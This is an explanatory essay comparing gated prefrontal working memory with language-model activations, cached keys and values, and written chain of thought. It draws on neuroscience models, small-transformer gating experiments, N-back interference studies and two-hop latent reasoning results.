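# What Corresponds to Prefrontal Working Memory in a Reasoning Language Model: Internal Activations or the Written Chain of Thought

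## Gated working memory in the prefrontal cortex and the two candidates in a language model

Working memory holds information for a short time so that it can guide what comes next. For example, someone adding 47 and 38 mentally holds the carried 1 while adding the tens. In humans and other primates, this ability depends heavily on the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, working with the basal ganglia, a group of nuclei deep in the brain that also help select movements. The term entered psychology in 1960, when George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram used it for keeping goals and subgoals in mind while carrying out a plan. It has since gained many other meanings, but *Computational Neuroscientific Models of Working Memory*, by Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly, keeps the 1960 one, which ties the memory to how a person uses it.

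A reasoning language model is a neural network that writes out intermediate steps as text before it gives an answer. It has to carry partial results from one step to the next, and it can keep them in the numbers inside the network or in the text it has written. Either might serve as the model's equivalent of prefrontal working memory. Whether one does depends on what prefrontal working memory does in a brain, and neuroscientists have a fairly definite answer to that.

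### How prefrontal cells hold information

Much of the evidence comes from monkeys performing delayed-response tasks. In one such task, a light flashes at one spot on a screen, and the monkey must keep its eyes on a central point until that point disappears, then look to where the light was. In 1971 two groups, Fuster and Alexander, and Kubota and Niki, reported that neurons in the prefrontal cortex keep firing through delays of this kind, when the animal can see no cue for what to do.

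The usual explanation is mutual excitation. Cells that respond to the same location excite one another, so the group keeps firing after the light has gone, and the network settles into a state that small disturbances do not dislodge (modellers call this an attractor). Hazy and colleagues describe cells in one layer of the prefrontal cortex that suit this job because they have dense connections to their neighbours and many NMDA receptors. These receptors behave somewhat like switches, and once open, they feed further current into cells that are already active. Other channels keep the silent cells silent. When M. Wang and colleagues blocked NMDA receptors on these cells in monkeys in 2013, the sustained firing stopped and the animals did worse on a spatial memory task. Areas further back in the cortex can also sustain activity, but only for a few hundred milliseconds, and the next stimulus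 overwrites it.

In some recordings, firing during the delay rises and falls or seems to vanish, although the animal still remembers. One proposal, activity-silent working memory, is that temporarily strengthened connections hold the item until something reactivates it. Hazy and colleagues suspect that the brain relies on this mechanism when it only needs to hold an item, and that more demanding uses need sustained firing. The dispute is somewhat relevant to language models, because part of what they store stays unchanged until a later computation reads it.

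### Opening and closing the gate

A loop that resists distraction will resist new information too. Working memory has to do both, hold firmly and update quickly, and no fixed setting of the connections gives both. Hence the idea of a gate, a control that switches between the two. The cleanest statement of it comes from machine learning, in the long short-term memory network (LSTM) that Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. Each memory cell has a state $s$ and an output $y$:

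$$s(t) = s(t-1) + i(t)\,g(t), \qquad y(t) = o(t)\,h(s(t))$$

Here $g(t)$ is the candidate new content and $h$ is a fixed function of the stored state. The input gate $i(t)$ and the output gate $o(t)$ lie between 0 and 1, and the network learns when to open them. When $i = 0$, the state does not change, whatever the input. When $o = 0$, the cell keeps its content but does not affect the rest of the network. Schmidhuber and colleagues soon found that the stored state keeps growing when a task runs continuously, so they added a third gate that clears old content.

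The basal ganglia look better suited to gating working memory than dopamine, which an early proposal favoured. Dopamine is a chemical signal that spreads across the prefrontal cortex, so it can hardly update one item and leave another unchanged. The basal ganglia connect to the frontal cortex through many parallel loops, which could update items separately. *Making working memory work* (O'Reilly and Frank, 2006) presents the model that most later work starts from, usually known as PBWM (prefrontal cortex, basal ganglia working memory).

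In this model, the gate is closed by default. One output nucleus of the basal ganglia fires constantly, inhibiting the thalamus, a relay station that would otherwise excite the prefrontal cortex. When a set of "Go" cells in the striatum (the input side of the basal ganglia) fires, it briefly silences that nucleus. The thalamus can then excite its patch of prefrontal cortex, which stores whatever input it is receiving at that moment. The gate closes again, and the patch maintains that content through its own sustained firing. Opposing "NoGo" cells keep the gate closed so that the old content stays.

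In PBWM, the patches are called stripes. They are small, relatively isolated groups of interconnected neurons, each with its own loop through the basal ganglia, so they can be updated separately. *Banishing the Homunculus*, an earlier account of the model by the same researchers, Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly, puts the number in the human prefrontal cortex at perhaps 20,000.

Some of this anatomy is conjecture. Hazy and colleagues acknowledge in their review that nobody has done the experiments that would show whether anatomical stripes are the units that open and close together, and they treat the exact role of the NoGo cells as unsettled. Humphries (2025) describes a more basic problem in *The Computational Bottleneck of Basal Ganglia Output*. If the basal ganglia work by releasing the thalamus from inhibition, their output cells should fall quiet during behaviour, yet many of them fire more.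 He proposes instead that each output cell sets the weight of a pattern spread over its targets. The basal ganglia would then still control cortical activity, but more subtly than by opening and closing separate gates. For a comparison with a machine, the functional claim matters more than the wiring, and it could still hold if much of the account of the wiring were revised.

The 2006 model focused on what enters working memory. Later versions added a separate output gate, since not everything stored is relevant at the same moment. Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank (2021), in *Analogous computations in working memory input, output and motor gating*, designed a task that separates the two gates. A participant holds one letter and one symbol, say O and %. When an X appears in a red frame, the participant reports whether it matches the stored letter and then replaces that letter with X. The output gate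 lets only the stored O into the comparison, so the response is "different". The input gate opens for the letter's stripe and leaves the % alone. In a blue frame, the participant makes the same comparison but does not store the X. People responded more slowly when what either gate had to do changed from one trial to the next, and electrical recordings from the scalp showed a distinct, partly overlapping signature for each gate. Scalp recordings cannot show that the basal ganglia did the gating, but a review by Chatham and Badre (2015), *Multiple gates on working memory*, reports key evidence that they have a role at both input and output.

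### The 1-2-AX task, symbol by symbol

The 1-2-AX task is the standard demonstration that one gate for the whole memory is not enough. Symbols appear one at a time, and the participant presses the right key for the final symbol of a target sequence and the left key for every other symbol. If the most recent digit was a 1, the target is an A followed immediately by an X. If it was a 2, the target is a B followed immediately by a Y. Distractors such as C or Z can also appear.

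Working memory has to hold the digit through any number of letter pairs while the letters keep changing. This requires two stripes, an outer one for the digit and an inner one for the letter. The table traces one stream of eleven symbols.

| Symbol | What the input gates do | Outer stripe | Inner stripe | Stored items that settle the key | Key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | outer opens, 1 goes in | 1 | empty | none | left |
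| C | both stay shut | 1 | empty | none | left |
| A | inner opens, A goes in | 1 | A | none | left |
| X | both stay shut | 1 | A | 1 and A | right |
| B | inner opens, B replaces A | 1 | B | none | left |
| X | both stay shut | 1 | B | 1 and B | left |
| 2 | outer opens, 2 replaces 1 | 2 | B | none | left |
| A | inner opens, A replaces B | 2 | A | none | left |
| X | both stay shut | 2 | A | 2 and A | left |
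| B | inner opens, B replaces A | 2 | B | none | left |
| Y | both stay shut | 2 | B | 2 and B | right |

The distractor C briefly activates the model's prefrontal cortex, but no Go signal follows and the activity fades, while the 1 persists. A followed by X appears twice, and the correct key for the X differs because the outer stripe holds a 1 the first time and a 2 the second. A rule based only on the last two symbols can't get both right. A single gate for the whole memory also fails, because opening it for the A would erase the 1.

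The table shows one workable policy but omits a detail. In the sequence A, X, X, the second X is not a target, so a complete solution must also remove the A from working memory after the first X.

### How the gates learn

A theory of gated working memory has to explain how the gates open at the right moments. Otherwise it relies on a little person inside the head who decides when to open them, the homunculus of the paper's title. O'Reilly and Frank propose that the gates learn when to open by trial and error, from reward.

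Learning what to store is difficult because storing the 1 brings no immediate reward. The reward comes several symbols later, when an A and an X arrive and the model presses the right key. The learning mechanism therefore has to credit the earlier act of storage for the later success, and credit only the stripe that held the useful item.

Dopamine can train the gates. When a tone reliably comes before a reward, dopamine cells that first fired at the reward begin to fire at the tone. In O'Reilly and Frank's model, a stripe stores a stimulus by chance and still holds it when the reward arrives. With repetition, the dopamine burst moves back to the moment the stimulus appears, which is also when the Go cells opened the gate, so the burst strengthens whatever made them fire. When an outcome is worse than expected, a dip in dopamine strengthens the NoGo cells instead. The model has a critic, which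 learns which stored contents go with reward, and an actor, the set of gates, which the critic trains. According to the paper's abstract, the model did as well as or better than standard networks trained by backpropagation on the 1-2-AX task. Backpropagation is the usual method of passing detailed error signals backwards through a network. The later review describes the model as considerably less powerful than an LSTM with full backpropagation through time.

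The drug studies that Hazy and colleagues report in *Banishing the Homunculus* fit the account. Low doses of haloperidol, which increase bursts of dopamine, helped healthy volunteers update working memory with task-relevant letters but not with distractors. When the rules changed and the previously relevant letters became distractors, the volunteers had trouble ignoring them. This second effect would be expected if the drug strengthened the habit of letting those particular letters into memory, but not if it simply improved memory. The evidence is indirect because the drugs act on more than the gates.

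A system can carry information across a delay without gated working memory. Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut trained a plain recurrent network, without gates or special storage cells, to repeat short lists in order. It succeeded after hundreds of thousands of trials. The pattern for each item rotated away from the output, then back again when that item was due. Hazy and colleagues interpret this as a model of practised, automatic behaviour and reserve gating for controlled behaviour, such as planning or working through a new problem.

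### Why capacity is limited

People can hold only a few items in working memory at once, commonly estimated at about four. Some researchers explain this limit with a fixed number of slots, others with a shared resource that leaves less for each item as more are added. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* (Soni and Frank, 2025) tests PBWM on a task that presents several coloured bars at different angles and later requires the model to reproduce the colour that went with one angle. The model can merge similar colours into a single stripe, which loses some precision, and it learns from reward when to do so.

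The merging networks beat networks that could not merge, even when those had more stripes than items to remember. More stripes meant more ways of storing and retrieving items, and so more ways to assign credit to the wrong one. Soni and Frank conclude that the limit may come more from the difficulty of learning to manage many stores than from a shortage of tissue. If so, a machine with enormous storage could still show a small effective capacity if it lacked a well-trained policy for using the space.

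### Six tests

Hazy and colleagues list six demands that a task like 1-2-AX makes on working memory: rapid updating, robust maintenance, separate representations, selective updating, influence on processing elsewhere, and learning what to gate and when. Some of these overlap when used to judge a machine, and the list predates current accounts of output gating and capacity. Merging the overlapping demands and adding output gating and capacity gives six tests for any candidate for gated working memory.

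1. Holding over a delay: information stays available for a later step while other processing goes on in between.
2. Selective storage: the system stores what the task needs, keeps out what it does not, and can replace one item without disturbing the others.
3. Selective use: when several items are in store, only those relevant to the current step influence it.
4. Limited capacity: performance falls as the number of items that the system must hold at the same time rises.
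5. Causal control of behaviour: changing a stored item, and nothing else, changes what the system does next in the way that the new item calls for.
6. Storage learned from reward: reward for the eventual outcome shapes what the system stores and when it uses it.

Some of these tests give stronger evidence of working memory than others. Botvinick and Plaut's network would pass the test of holding information over a delay, but so would a tape recorder. Limited capacity is weak evidence because many systems get worse under load for reasons unrelated to working memory. Selective storage and selective use test the theory most directly, because a gate must be able to block information as well as let it through. The test of causal control guards against a common mistake in work on neural networks. Researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that reads information out of a network's internal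 activations, and a probe can succeed on information that the network never uses.

### What a language model computes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer adds something to it. The running total at each token position is the residual stream. Writing $x_t^{\ell}$ for its value at position $t$ on entry to layer $\ell$,

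$$x_t^{\ell+1} = x_t^{\ell} + a_t^{\ell} + m_t^{\ell}$$

The term $m$ comes from a small network that works on one position at a time. The term $a$ comes from attention, the only part of the machinery that moves information between positions. At each layer, each position computes three vectors from its residual stream: a query, a key and a value. Position $t$ compares its query with the keys of every position up to and including its own, and collects their values in proportion to the match:

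$$a_t = W \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{ts}\, v_s, \qquad \alpha_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the keys, $W$ is a learned matrix, and the weights $\alpha$ add up to one. Each layer runs many such comparisons in parallel. Soni and Frank describe storage in their model in the same terms, with the angle of a bar as the query that finds the stripe holding its colour. The two systems are alike in how they find stored items. Gating requires more than this, but researchers have found something very like it in a small transformer, the type of network described here, after training it on a human working-memory task.

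A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers. At the end, the model turns the residual stream at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and starts the next pass, so a thousand tokens of output take about a thousand passes.

Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so later text never changes the keys and values of earlier positions. The software therefore caches them instead of recomputing them on every pass. Activations are the numbers a network computes in a forward pass, and "internal activations" covers two things with different lifetimes. The residual stream of the current position exists for one pass, and the next pass starts from a new token. The cached keys and values last as long as the text does. They are projections of the residual streams of earlier positions,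 so some of what a position computed remains available after its pass ends.

The cache only saves recomputation. If the software discarded it and ran the model over the same text again, it would get the same vectors back, apart from rounding. The text and the network therefore jointly determine everything in the cache, though the cache can hold a great deal that the text does not state.

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that the model writes before its final answer. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a large body of text. They then train it on problems with checkable answers, making the tokens of successful attempts more probable. The reward usually depends mainly on the final answer, so the model gets no direct instruction about which intermediate results to write down.

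### One partial result, three places to keep it

Take the question "What is 17 times 6, plus 5?" On the way to 107, something has to hold 102.

The model may write "17 × 6 = 102" and then "102 + 5 = 107". The 102 is then in the text, and every later pass can read it, starting from the first layer.

The model may instead compute 102 without writing it, in the middle layers of the pass that produces the answer, and add the 5 in later layers. The residual stream then holds the partial result, which has to last only from the layers that compute it to the layers that use it.

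An earlier position may instead do the multiplication, perhaps the one where the model reads the 6 or the comma after it. The result goes into that position's cached keys and values, and a later position fetches it by attention. Attention at layer 20 reads keys and values from layer 20, so if the earlier position reaches the result only at layer 35, later positions can't use it in their first 34 layers. This is a problem if the next step needs those layers. Writing the result as a token avoids it by making the result available to later positions from the first layer.

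The written route is also limited, because each pass adds only one token to the text. One choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the residual stream behind it consists of thousands of numbers. This limit looks a little like an input gate, since something has to determine which of the pass's results get written down. The cache has no such limit. Every position writes keys and values at every layer, whether or not they will be needed, and nothing erases them while the text remains in view. If the cache selects information at all, the selection must happen in what each position puts into its vectors or in which vectors later queries pick out.

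### What would count as evidence

The first candidate for the role of prefrontal working memory is the model's internal activations, in both the residual stream and the cache. Evidence for the residual stream would be a partial result that appears in the middle layers, that later layers use, and that changes the answer when an experimenter replaces it with another. Replacing activations in one run with those from another, to see what changes, is called activation patching. Evidence for the cache would come from patching an earlier position while leaving the text unchanged. If the vectors at the comma after the 6 are replaced with those from a run on "17 times 7" (119), and the model answers 124, then the cache was holding the product. To demonstrate gating, an experiment would also have to show that the model stores or fetches some items and not others, depending on the task.

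Editing the written chain of thought is the natural way to test the second candidate. If the written 102 is changed to 112 and the model goes on to answer 117, it used the written number. If it still answers 107, it held the product somewhere else or worked it out again. Deleting the reasoning altogether is a weaker test because it also removes forward passes, and the model may have needed the extra computation more than the words. On the remaining tests, the evidence would be that accuracy falls when the model must keep many results available at once, and that what it writes down changes when the reward changes.

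One objection to treating the written text as working memory doesn't depend on any experiment. Hazy and colleagues associate working memory with maintaining representations without external stimuli, and written reasoning seems to be an external stimulus, more like a notebook than something held in the head. But the model wrote the text itself, and the six tests concern how a store behaves, not where it is. The objection will matter more to a strict reader of the neuroscience than to someone who cares mainly about function.

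The two candidates are also hard to separate in practice. A written 102 has cached vectors at its position, and these may encode more than the digits, such as that the number is a product and that an addition is still to come. Editing the text changes those vectors too, so an edit that changes the answer shows only that the model depended on the text or on something it computed from the text. Only patching the activations while keeping the text fixed can distinguish the two.

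## A small transformer trained on a human working-memory task

In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024) tested whether training would produce gates in a transformer that had none built in. The transformer was small enough to analyze in detail, and they patched its activations while keeping the text fixed. Their task is a text version of the one that Rac-Lubashevsky and Michael Frank, a co-author of both this paper and PBWM, used to separate the input gate from the output gate in people.

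### The task as text

Two registers, Reg0 and Reg1, each hold one symbol. The network reads groups of four tokens: an instruction ("store" or "ignore"), a register, a symbol and an answer. The answer is "same" if the register already holds that symbol, and "different" otherwise. After this comparison, "store" replaces the register's symbol with the new one, and "ignore" leaves the register unchanged.

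In the paper's example, Reg0 starts with Sym4 and Reg1 with Sym3.

| Group | Tokens before the answer | Symbol in the named register | Answer | Reg0 afterwards | Reg1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | store Reg0 Sym5 | Sym4 | different | Sym5 | Sym3 |
| 2 | store Reg1 Sym3 | Sym3 | same | Sym5 | Sym3 |
| 3 | ignore Reg1 Sym4 | Sym3 | different | Sym5 | Sym3 |
| 4 | ignore Reg0 Sym5 | Sym5 | same | Sym5 | Sym3 |

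The network isn't given the register contents and has to infer them from earlier groups. In this example it can do this only for groups 3 and 4, because the starting symbols don't appear in the text. The paper doesn't explain how a network could answer groups 1 and 2, so its accuracy figures presumably depend on a detail of the set-up that it omits.

Both registers draw on the same pool of symbols, so you can't tell a symbol's register from the symbol itself. Always answering "different" would be right about 66% of the time. The best shortcut that Traylor and colleagues tried scored 80%. It answers "same" whenever another group stores that symbol in that register, even if another symbol has since replaced it.

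The network has two layers, each with two attention heads that compare queries with keys in parallel. It lacks the small per-position networks of a full transformer, so it processes context only through attention. It was trained for 60 passes over 100,000 sequences of ten groups each, and the training signal came only from its "same" and "different" predictions. For close study, the researchers picked a network that answered every test question correctly.

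### Keys as input gates, queries as output gates

In group 4 of the table, the network has to predict the answer at the position of the last Sym5. First-layer attention brings information from the "ignore" and "Reg0" just before it into that position, so its residual stream describes the whole group. The same has already happened at the symbol positions in earlier groups. On average, the first-layer heads place 85.8% of their attention on tokens in the same group.

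In the second layer, each symbol position turns this summary into a key, and the last position forms a query that depends on its register, Reg0. The key from group 1 matches because it combines "store" with Reg0, so the network reads the value at that position. Group 2 doesn't match because it has the wrong register, and group 3 doesn't match because it has both the wrong register and an "ignore".

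The paper traces this lookup but not the comparison of the two symbols that follows. After the lookup, a network like this can only add vectors, and no sum of one term for each symbol can show whether the symbols are equal. Some of the comparison must therefore happen in the attention weights.

The attention shares across the test set are consistent with gating. Keys from ignored groups received 0.4% of the second layer's attention, and keys from stored groups received 86.8%. Keys that matched the register in question received 92.5%, against 3.3% for the others. The group that had most recently stored something in that register received 70.2%. If these figures are comparable, about a sixth of the attention went to stored items that were out of date or in the wrong register, so the gating was slightly imperfect even though the network made no errors.

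Attention shares don't show what causes an answer, so Traylor and colleagues used path patching, a form of activation patching that replaces a vector along one chosen route and leaves the others unchanged. Their example puts Sym5 in Reg0 and Sym3 in Reg1, replaces Sym3 with Sym4, and then presents Sym4 with Reg1, so the correct answer is "same".

First they replaced the keys of the group that stored Sym4 with keys from a run in which that group's instruction was "ignore", keeping everything else fixed. Attention moved away from the group, as it did in every such test, and the answer became "different". Keys from a run in which the group's register was Reg0 also changed the answer, because attention fell back on Sym3, now the latest entry for Reg1. The same edit to the group that had stored Sym3 changed nothing, since Sym4 had already replaced it.

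Then they replaced the query with one from a run in which the last group named Reg0. Attention moved to Sym5, and the answer became "different". When they also replaced the stored Sym5 with Sym4, the answer went back to "same". Changing the last group's instruction or symbol in the query did not move attention, and no edit to the query made the network attend to an ignored group.

Keys therefore control whether the network can find an item later, and under which register, while queries control which item it uses now. This is strong evidence of causal control, because when the researchers changed single vectors inside the network, the answer changed as the task rules required.

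The extended version of *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations* (Soni, Traylor and colleagues, April 2026) answers a possible objection to treating the key and query as two gates, which is that attention always multiplies them together. It argues that the brain's gates also depend on each other, since an item can't leave working memory unless it has entered. It adds that editing a key makes one item unreachable, while editing the query redirects attention to another item.

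### When training produces gates

Traylor and colleagues then trained 20 more networks of the same design from different random starting points. Five answered every test question correctly, and the other fifteen scored between 94% and 99.99%. The researchers repeated the key and query edits on all 20 and counted how often the answer changed as it should. Three of the five perfect networks reached 100% on both edits less than halfway through training. Many of the imperfect ones never did, and some scored as low as 49%. In many networks, the training error dropped sharply around when the gating scores jumped, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the network had suddenly learned a gating policy.

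The link between gating and performance is a correlation over a small sample. Still, the results show that a network can score 94% or more on a working-memory task without gating in this sense, so a high score alone is weak evidence of gating.

Soni and colleagues tested whether attention produces gates regardless of the task. They made two easier versions of the task in which each register had its own symbols. In one, the symbols to ignore came from the registers' symbols, so the network still had to distinguish "store" from "ignore". In the other, the symbols to ignore came from a separate set, so the network could learn which symbols never mattered. They then tested the trained networks on symbol-register pairings that were absent from training.

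| Training task | Input gating learned | Output gating learned | Accuracy on new pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared symbols, 5% held back | yes | yes | 99.7% |
| Separate symbols for each register, ignored symbols mixed in | yes | no | 77.2% |
| Separate symbols for each register and for ignored items | no | no | 88.6% |

The gates appeared only where the task required them, which counts against the view that any transformer gates because of its design. The last two rows show that more gating did not always mean better generalisation. Soni and colleagues suspect that the networks in the last row relied on memorised shortcuts, because their accuracy on familiar pairings also fell, to 80.8%, when the test mixed those pairings with new ones.

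Soni and colleagues also added a third register. Accuracy settled at 95.4%, compared with an average of about 98% for the 20 two-register networks, and doubling the training made little difference. Networks that had first learned the two-register task passed 95% within a few rounds of training. Training first on the separate-symbol version helped much less. Since the whole sequence stayed available to attention, they attribute the difficulty to learning to manage the registers, as Soni and Frank did for the brain model. A drop of about three points after adding one register is weak evidence of a capacity limit, though limited storage space does not as easily explain why earlier practice helped.

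### Where the item is between storage and use

This network keeps a stored symbol from one group to the next in the second layer's keys and values at earlier positions, which a language model holds in its cache. The residual stream at the current position reads from this store by supplying the query and receiving the value that attention retrieves, and writes to it by producing a key and value for later positions.

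*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) describes a transformer trained to look up variables in short programs as using its residual stream as an addressable memory, with attention heads moving information between positions. This account differs mostly in wording from one that places the memory in the cached keys and values, because those are computed from the residual streams at earlier positions.

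This store differs more from a prefrontal stripe, because ignored and replaced symbols all stay in the transformer's cache. In PBWM, a closed gate keeps an item out, and a new item overwrites the old one. Path patching showed that the transformer keeps replaced symbols: attention fell back on Sym3, which Sym4 had supposedly replaced. The transformer's input gate works like a label that stops later queries from matching an item. No later token can change an earlier key, so the newer entry for a register has to outscore the older one every time.

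*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues on similar grounds that a cache preserves information by accumulating it rather than selectively maintaining it, and that it lacks the update-and-protect logic of working memory. The small transformer's results answer half of this argument, because training can supply the selection, and in the best networks the labels worked perfectly. But although the network's behaviour meets the test of selective storage, it does not erase old contents, so its protection from them depends on the labels continuing to work. A stripe that has overwritten its old content no longer holds anything that could be confused with the new.

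### Persistent firing or a silent trace

*Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory* calls persistent firing the dominant of the two accounts of how the prefrontal cortex keeps an item in working memory. One of the main reasons, according to *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance*, is that animals make more errors on trials when firing during the delay is weaker.

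Stokes (2015) argues in *‘Activity-silent’ working memory in prefrontal cortex* for the rival, activity-silent account, in which patterns of functional connectivity encode the memory. *Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex* describes a model by Mongillo and colleagues in which a stimulus briefly alters the synapses it activates, and firing can then return to normal. Any broad, uniform later input to the altered network produces a response specific to the memory. Experiments give this some support. According to *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity*, irrelevant stimuli or a magnetic pulse to the brain during the delay can make a faded memory readable again in recordings.

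Cached keys and values look much more like the silent trace. After the network writes them, they take no part in any computation until a query matches them. A key and its value also work like a temporary connection, since an input that resembles the key produces the value as output. But synaptic traces decay within seconds, while a cached vector stays unchanged for as long as the text remains in context. A uniform input is enough to read out Mongillo's network, whereas the cache needs a query that matches the right key.

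The transformer has no close counterpart to persistent firing, because no loop keeps a pattern active from one pass to the next. The nearest thing is an item that attention has just fetched into the current residual stream. *Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex* suggests that sustained firing may mark the item in the focus of attention, which helps readout but may not be needed for storage. If so, the brain and the transformer both have a silent store and an active copy of whatever is in use. If Hazy and colleagues are right that demanding tasks need sustained firing, the two systems are alike in their gating but not in how they hold an item.

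### A toy model, and later tests in large ones

The network has four attention heads and does one task. The 2024 paper did not test new symbols, and Traylor and colleagues note that on a related task with one register and two symbols, similar transformers struggled on data unlike their training data. Training also differed from PBWM's, because backpropagation adjusted every weight according to its share of the error, whereas PBWM's gates learn from a much cruder reward signal. Soni and colleagues compare the two because both signals arrive only when an answer is due. That makes the credit-assignment problem similar, but the transformer still did not learn from reward.

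Several later studies examined interference, the weak point of a store that never erases. *Unable to Forget* (June 2025) reported that models from 0.6 billion to over 600 billion parameters became steadily worse at retrieving information as interference from earlier items increased, with no sign of levelling off. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (March 2026) compared 39 models, and in all of them old information disrupted memory for new information more than the reverse. People learning paired items usually show the opposite pattern. *When Context Changes* (September 2026) describes such errors as competition among retained associations, with both the old and the updated statement still available to the model.

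*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, October 2026) is the closest look inside larger models. It tested 15 pretrained models, from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, on the N-back task, in which the model reads a stream of letters and reports whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. Median d′, a measure of performance that is 0 at chance, fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.52 at N = 6. Most errors came from lures, letters that matched one at a nearby but wrong distance. At N = 2, the models wrongly accepted 79% of the lures one place off, compared with 4% of other non-matches.

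When the models missed a true match, their most important heads were usually attending to the right letter. They were attending elsewhere in only 16% of cases at N = 2, 7% at N = 3 and 8% at N = 4. Sharpening attention raised d′ by a median of only 0.05. Gong then removed half of the letter information at every earlier position except the correct one, which raised d′ by a median of 0.60 and helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. In gating terms, the output gate let irrelevant items through to the decision. *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues, 2026) had already found signs of this interference in April, according to Gong, who tested it directly against the rival explanation that attention was imprecise.

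These models also retrieve information differently from the small transformer, whose query depended on the register and ignored the symbol. The heads that Gong identified seem to search for the letter itself, wherever it occurred, and the models make little use of the information they have computed about its distance. The architecture doesn't require this. When Gong trained two-layer transformers on N-back from scratch, their performance did not fall as N rose, which fits Soni and colleagues' finding that gates depend on what the training task demands.

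Gong's test does not replicate the 2024 experiment, because N-back has no "store" or "ignore" instruction to patch. It used GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5, which are all much weaker than the strongest systems of 2026. The models responded to each letter without writing any reasoning first.

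## Two-step questions answered without any written reasoning

The small transformer only had to keep symbols from its input. Working memory also has to hold intermediate results that a person works out, such as a carried 1 when adding. Two-hop questions test whether a language model can work out and hold such results without writing anything. Answering one takes two facts. The first gives an intermediate answer, called the bridge, which the question doesn't state. Working out the bridge in activations alone is called latent reasoning.

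Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". Stevie Wonder is the bridge between the song and the answer, his mother, Lula Hardaway. A model that reasons in writing can write "The singer is Stevie Wonder" and read it back, but a model that has to complete the prompt immediately must either identify the singer internally or reach the answer without identifying him.

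On the simplest account, the network retrieves the two facts in order, at different depths. At the position of "Superstition", the lower layers combine the words "the singer of 'Superstition'", and the layers above them add a representation of Stevie Wonder to the residual stream. Attention copies that representation to the position of "is", where the model has to produce the answer, and the network combines it there with the information that the answer should be a mother. Higher layers then retrieve Stevie Wonder's mother, and the final layers give "Lula" a high probability.

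A model can look up two facts in sequence within one forward pass only if it stores the second in a later layer than the first. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) gives the example of a first fact stored in layer 20 and a second in layer 10. The model needs the answer to the first step to look up the second fact, but by the time it has that answer, the pass has already gone through layer 10.

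### Right answers that skip the bridge

A correct answer is weak evidence that the model used the bridge. Many web pages about the song "Imagine" also mention Yoko Ono, so a model could answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" by association, without using John Lennon as a step. It could also have seen that exact question answered in its training data, or guess a common answer. Researchers call all of these shortcuts. A model can also use a shortcut and a real two-hop route at the same time, as researchers have seen in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

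One way to rule out shortcuts is to drop every question whose first and last entities might have appeared together in the training data. On the questions that remain, the best models could combine the facts 80% of the time when the bridge was a country and 5% of the time when it was a year. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy fell nearly threefold once direct shortcuts were removed. But filtering is never complete, because nobody can reliably search a whole pretraining corpus for every way of stating a fact.

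### Two invented facts, or one

Balesni and colleagues therefore invented 693 chains of facts, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a birth city, as in "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 of the chains, the training data contained both single facts and the two-hop question, answered with and without written reasoning, to give the model practice in combining facts. For the other 243, it contained only the single facts, each in 30 paraphrases. The researchers tested the model by asking for the spouse's birth city in those 243 chains.

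Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the single facts. All four did well on the test questions when they could write out the spouse's name first, but performed at chance when they could not. The two models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect gave the right city hardly more probability than a city drawn at random from the other answers.

If the only problem were that facts were stored in the wrong order, about half of the pairs should still work by chance. The researchers tested this in Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 and the second facts into layers 12 to 24, and the model still failed. They also added a training signal that pushed the residual stream at layer 10 towards the bridge, but the model learned to produce the bridge only for the questions it was trained on.

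Putting both facts in the same training document did help, but this is weaker evidence of two-step reasoning than it seems, because Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model then learns to go straight from Russ to Showing. Putting both facts in the prompt, among ten unrelated chains, also helped, so the model didn't have to recall them.

The strongest result came from questions that combined invented and natural facts. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B about 20 invented facts at a time, such as the favourite programming language of a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, and then asked for something true of that language, such as its release year. No document could link Nadia to a year, so the model could not answer by association. It recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the natural ones about 65% of the time. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without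 written reasoning, which is well above chance but only about a third of what it could have reached if it had always combined the facts it recalled.

Balesni and colleagues conclude that models can combine two separately learned facts as long as one comes from pretraining. But they tested only cases where the invented fact came first and the fact from pretraining came second. They could not explain why having one fact from pretraining makes such a difference.

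### Natural facts and newer models

In January 2026 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reported results for recent models on a dataset of natural facts. Without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions correctly, while Claude Opus 4, an older model, answered 31% and 7%. Adding the third hop therefore reduced Gemini's score by less than half and Claude Opus 4's by more than three quarters. Because the facts are natural, some of these answers may have come from shortcuts, but that alone would not easily explain why the newer model's score fell so much less.

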